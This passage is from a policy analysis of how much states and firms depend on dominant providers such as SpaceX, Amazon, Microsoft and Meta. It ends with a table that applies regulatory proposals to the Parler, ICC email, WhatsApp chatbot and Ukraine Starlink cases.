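Most of these projects still need SpaceX to reach orbit. Europe has its own rockets, but they fly less often and cost more. Amazon asked the FCC in January 2026 for two more years to launch half its satellites, partly because it could not get enough launches. SpaceX could slow its competitors by refusing to launch their satellites, but it could not switch off those already in orbit. Relying on its rockets is therefore less dangerous in a crisis than relying on its network. The danger returns after several years, when the owner has to replace its worn-out satellites.

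### Four cases

The table below applies the proposals to four earlier decisions: Amazon's suspension of Parler, the loss of the International Criminal Court prosecutor's Microsoft email, Meta's ban on rival chatbots, and the limits on SpaceX's service to Ukraine's military. It assumes that each rule was already in force and covered the company involved. This assumption favors carrier duties, which American law has never applied to cloud services. For Ukraine, several answers depend on whether SpaceX acted alone or the White House gave the order.

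| Proposal | Parler, 2021 | Court email, 2025 | WhatsApp, 2026 | Ukraine, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-carrier duty | Delayed, while Amazon justified the suspension | No effect, because sanctions would override the duty | Probably prevented | Probably prevented if SpaceX acted alone |
| Separation of AI from networks | No effect | No effect | Probably prevented, because WhatsApp's owner would have had no assistant to favour | No effect |
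| Access duty for rival AI | No effect | No effect | Prevented | No effect |
| Contract requiring notice and logs | Delayed by the notice period | Documented, showing who disabled the account | No effect, because Meta gave existing providers three months' notice | Documented, and perhaps prevented if nobody with authority would sign |
| Independent monitor inside the company | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented |
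| Section 706 or the Defense Production Act | No effect | No effect, because the president had imposed the sanctions | No effect | Prevented only if the president wanted the service to continue |
| Nationalised Starlink | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevented if Musk decided alone, but not if the White House did |
| Second provider | Not prevented, but Parler could have returned sooner | Not prevented, but the prosecutor could have switched at once | Not prevented, and other apps lack WhatsApp's users | Not prevented, but some units could have stayed connected |
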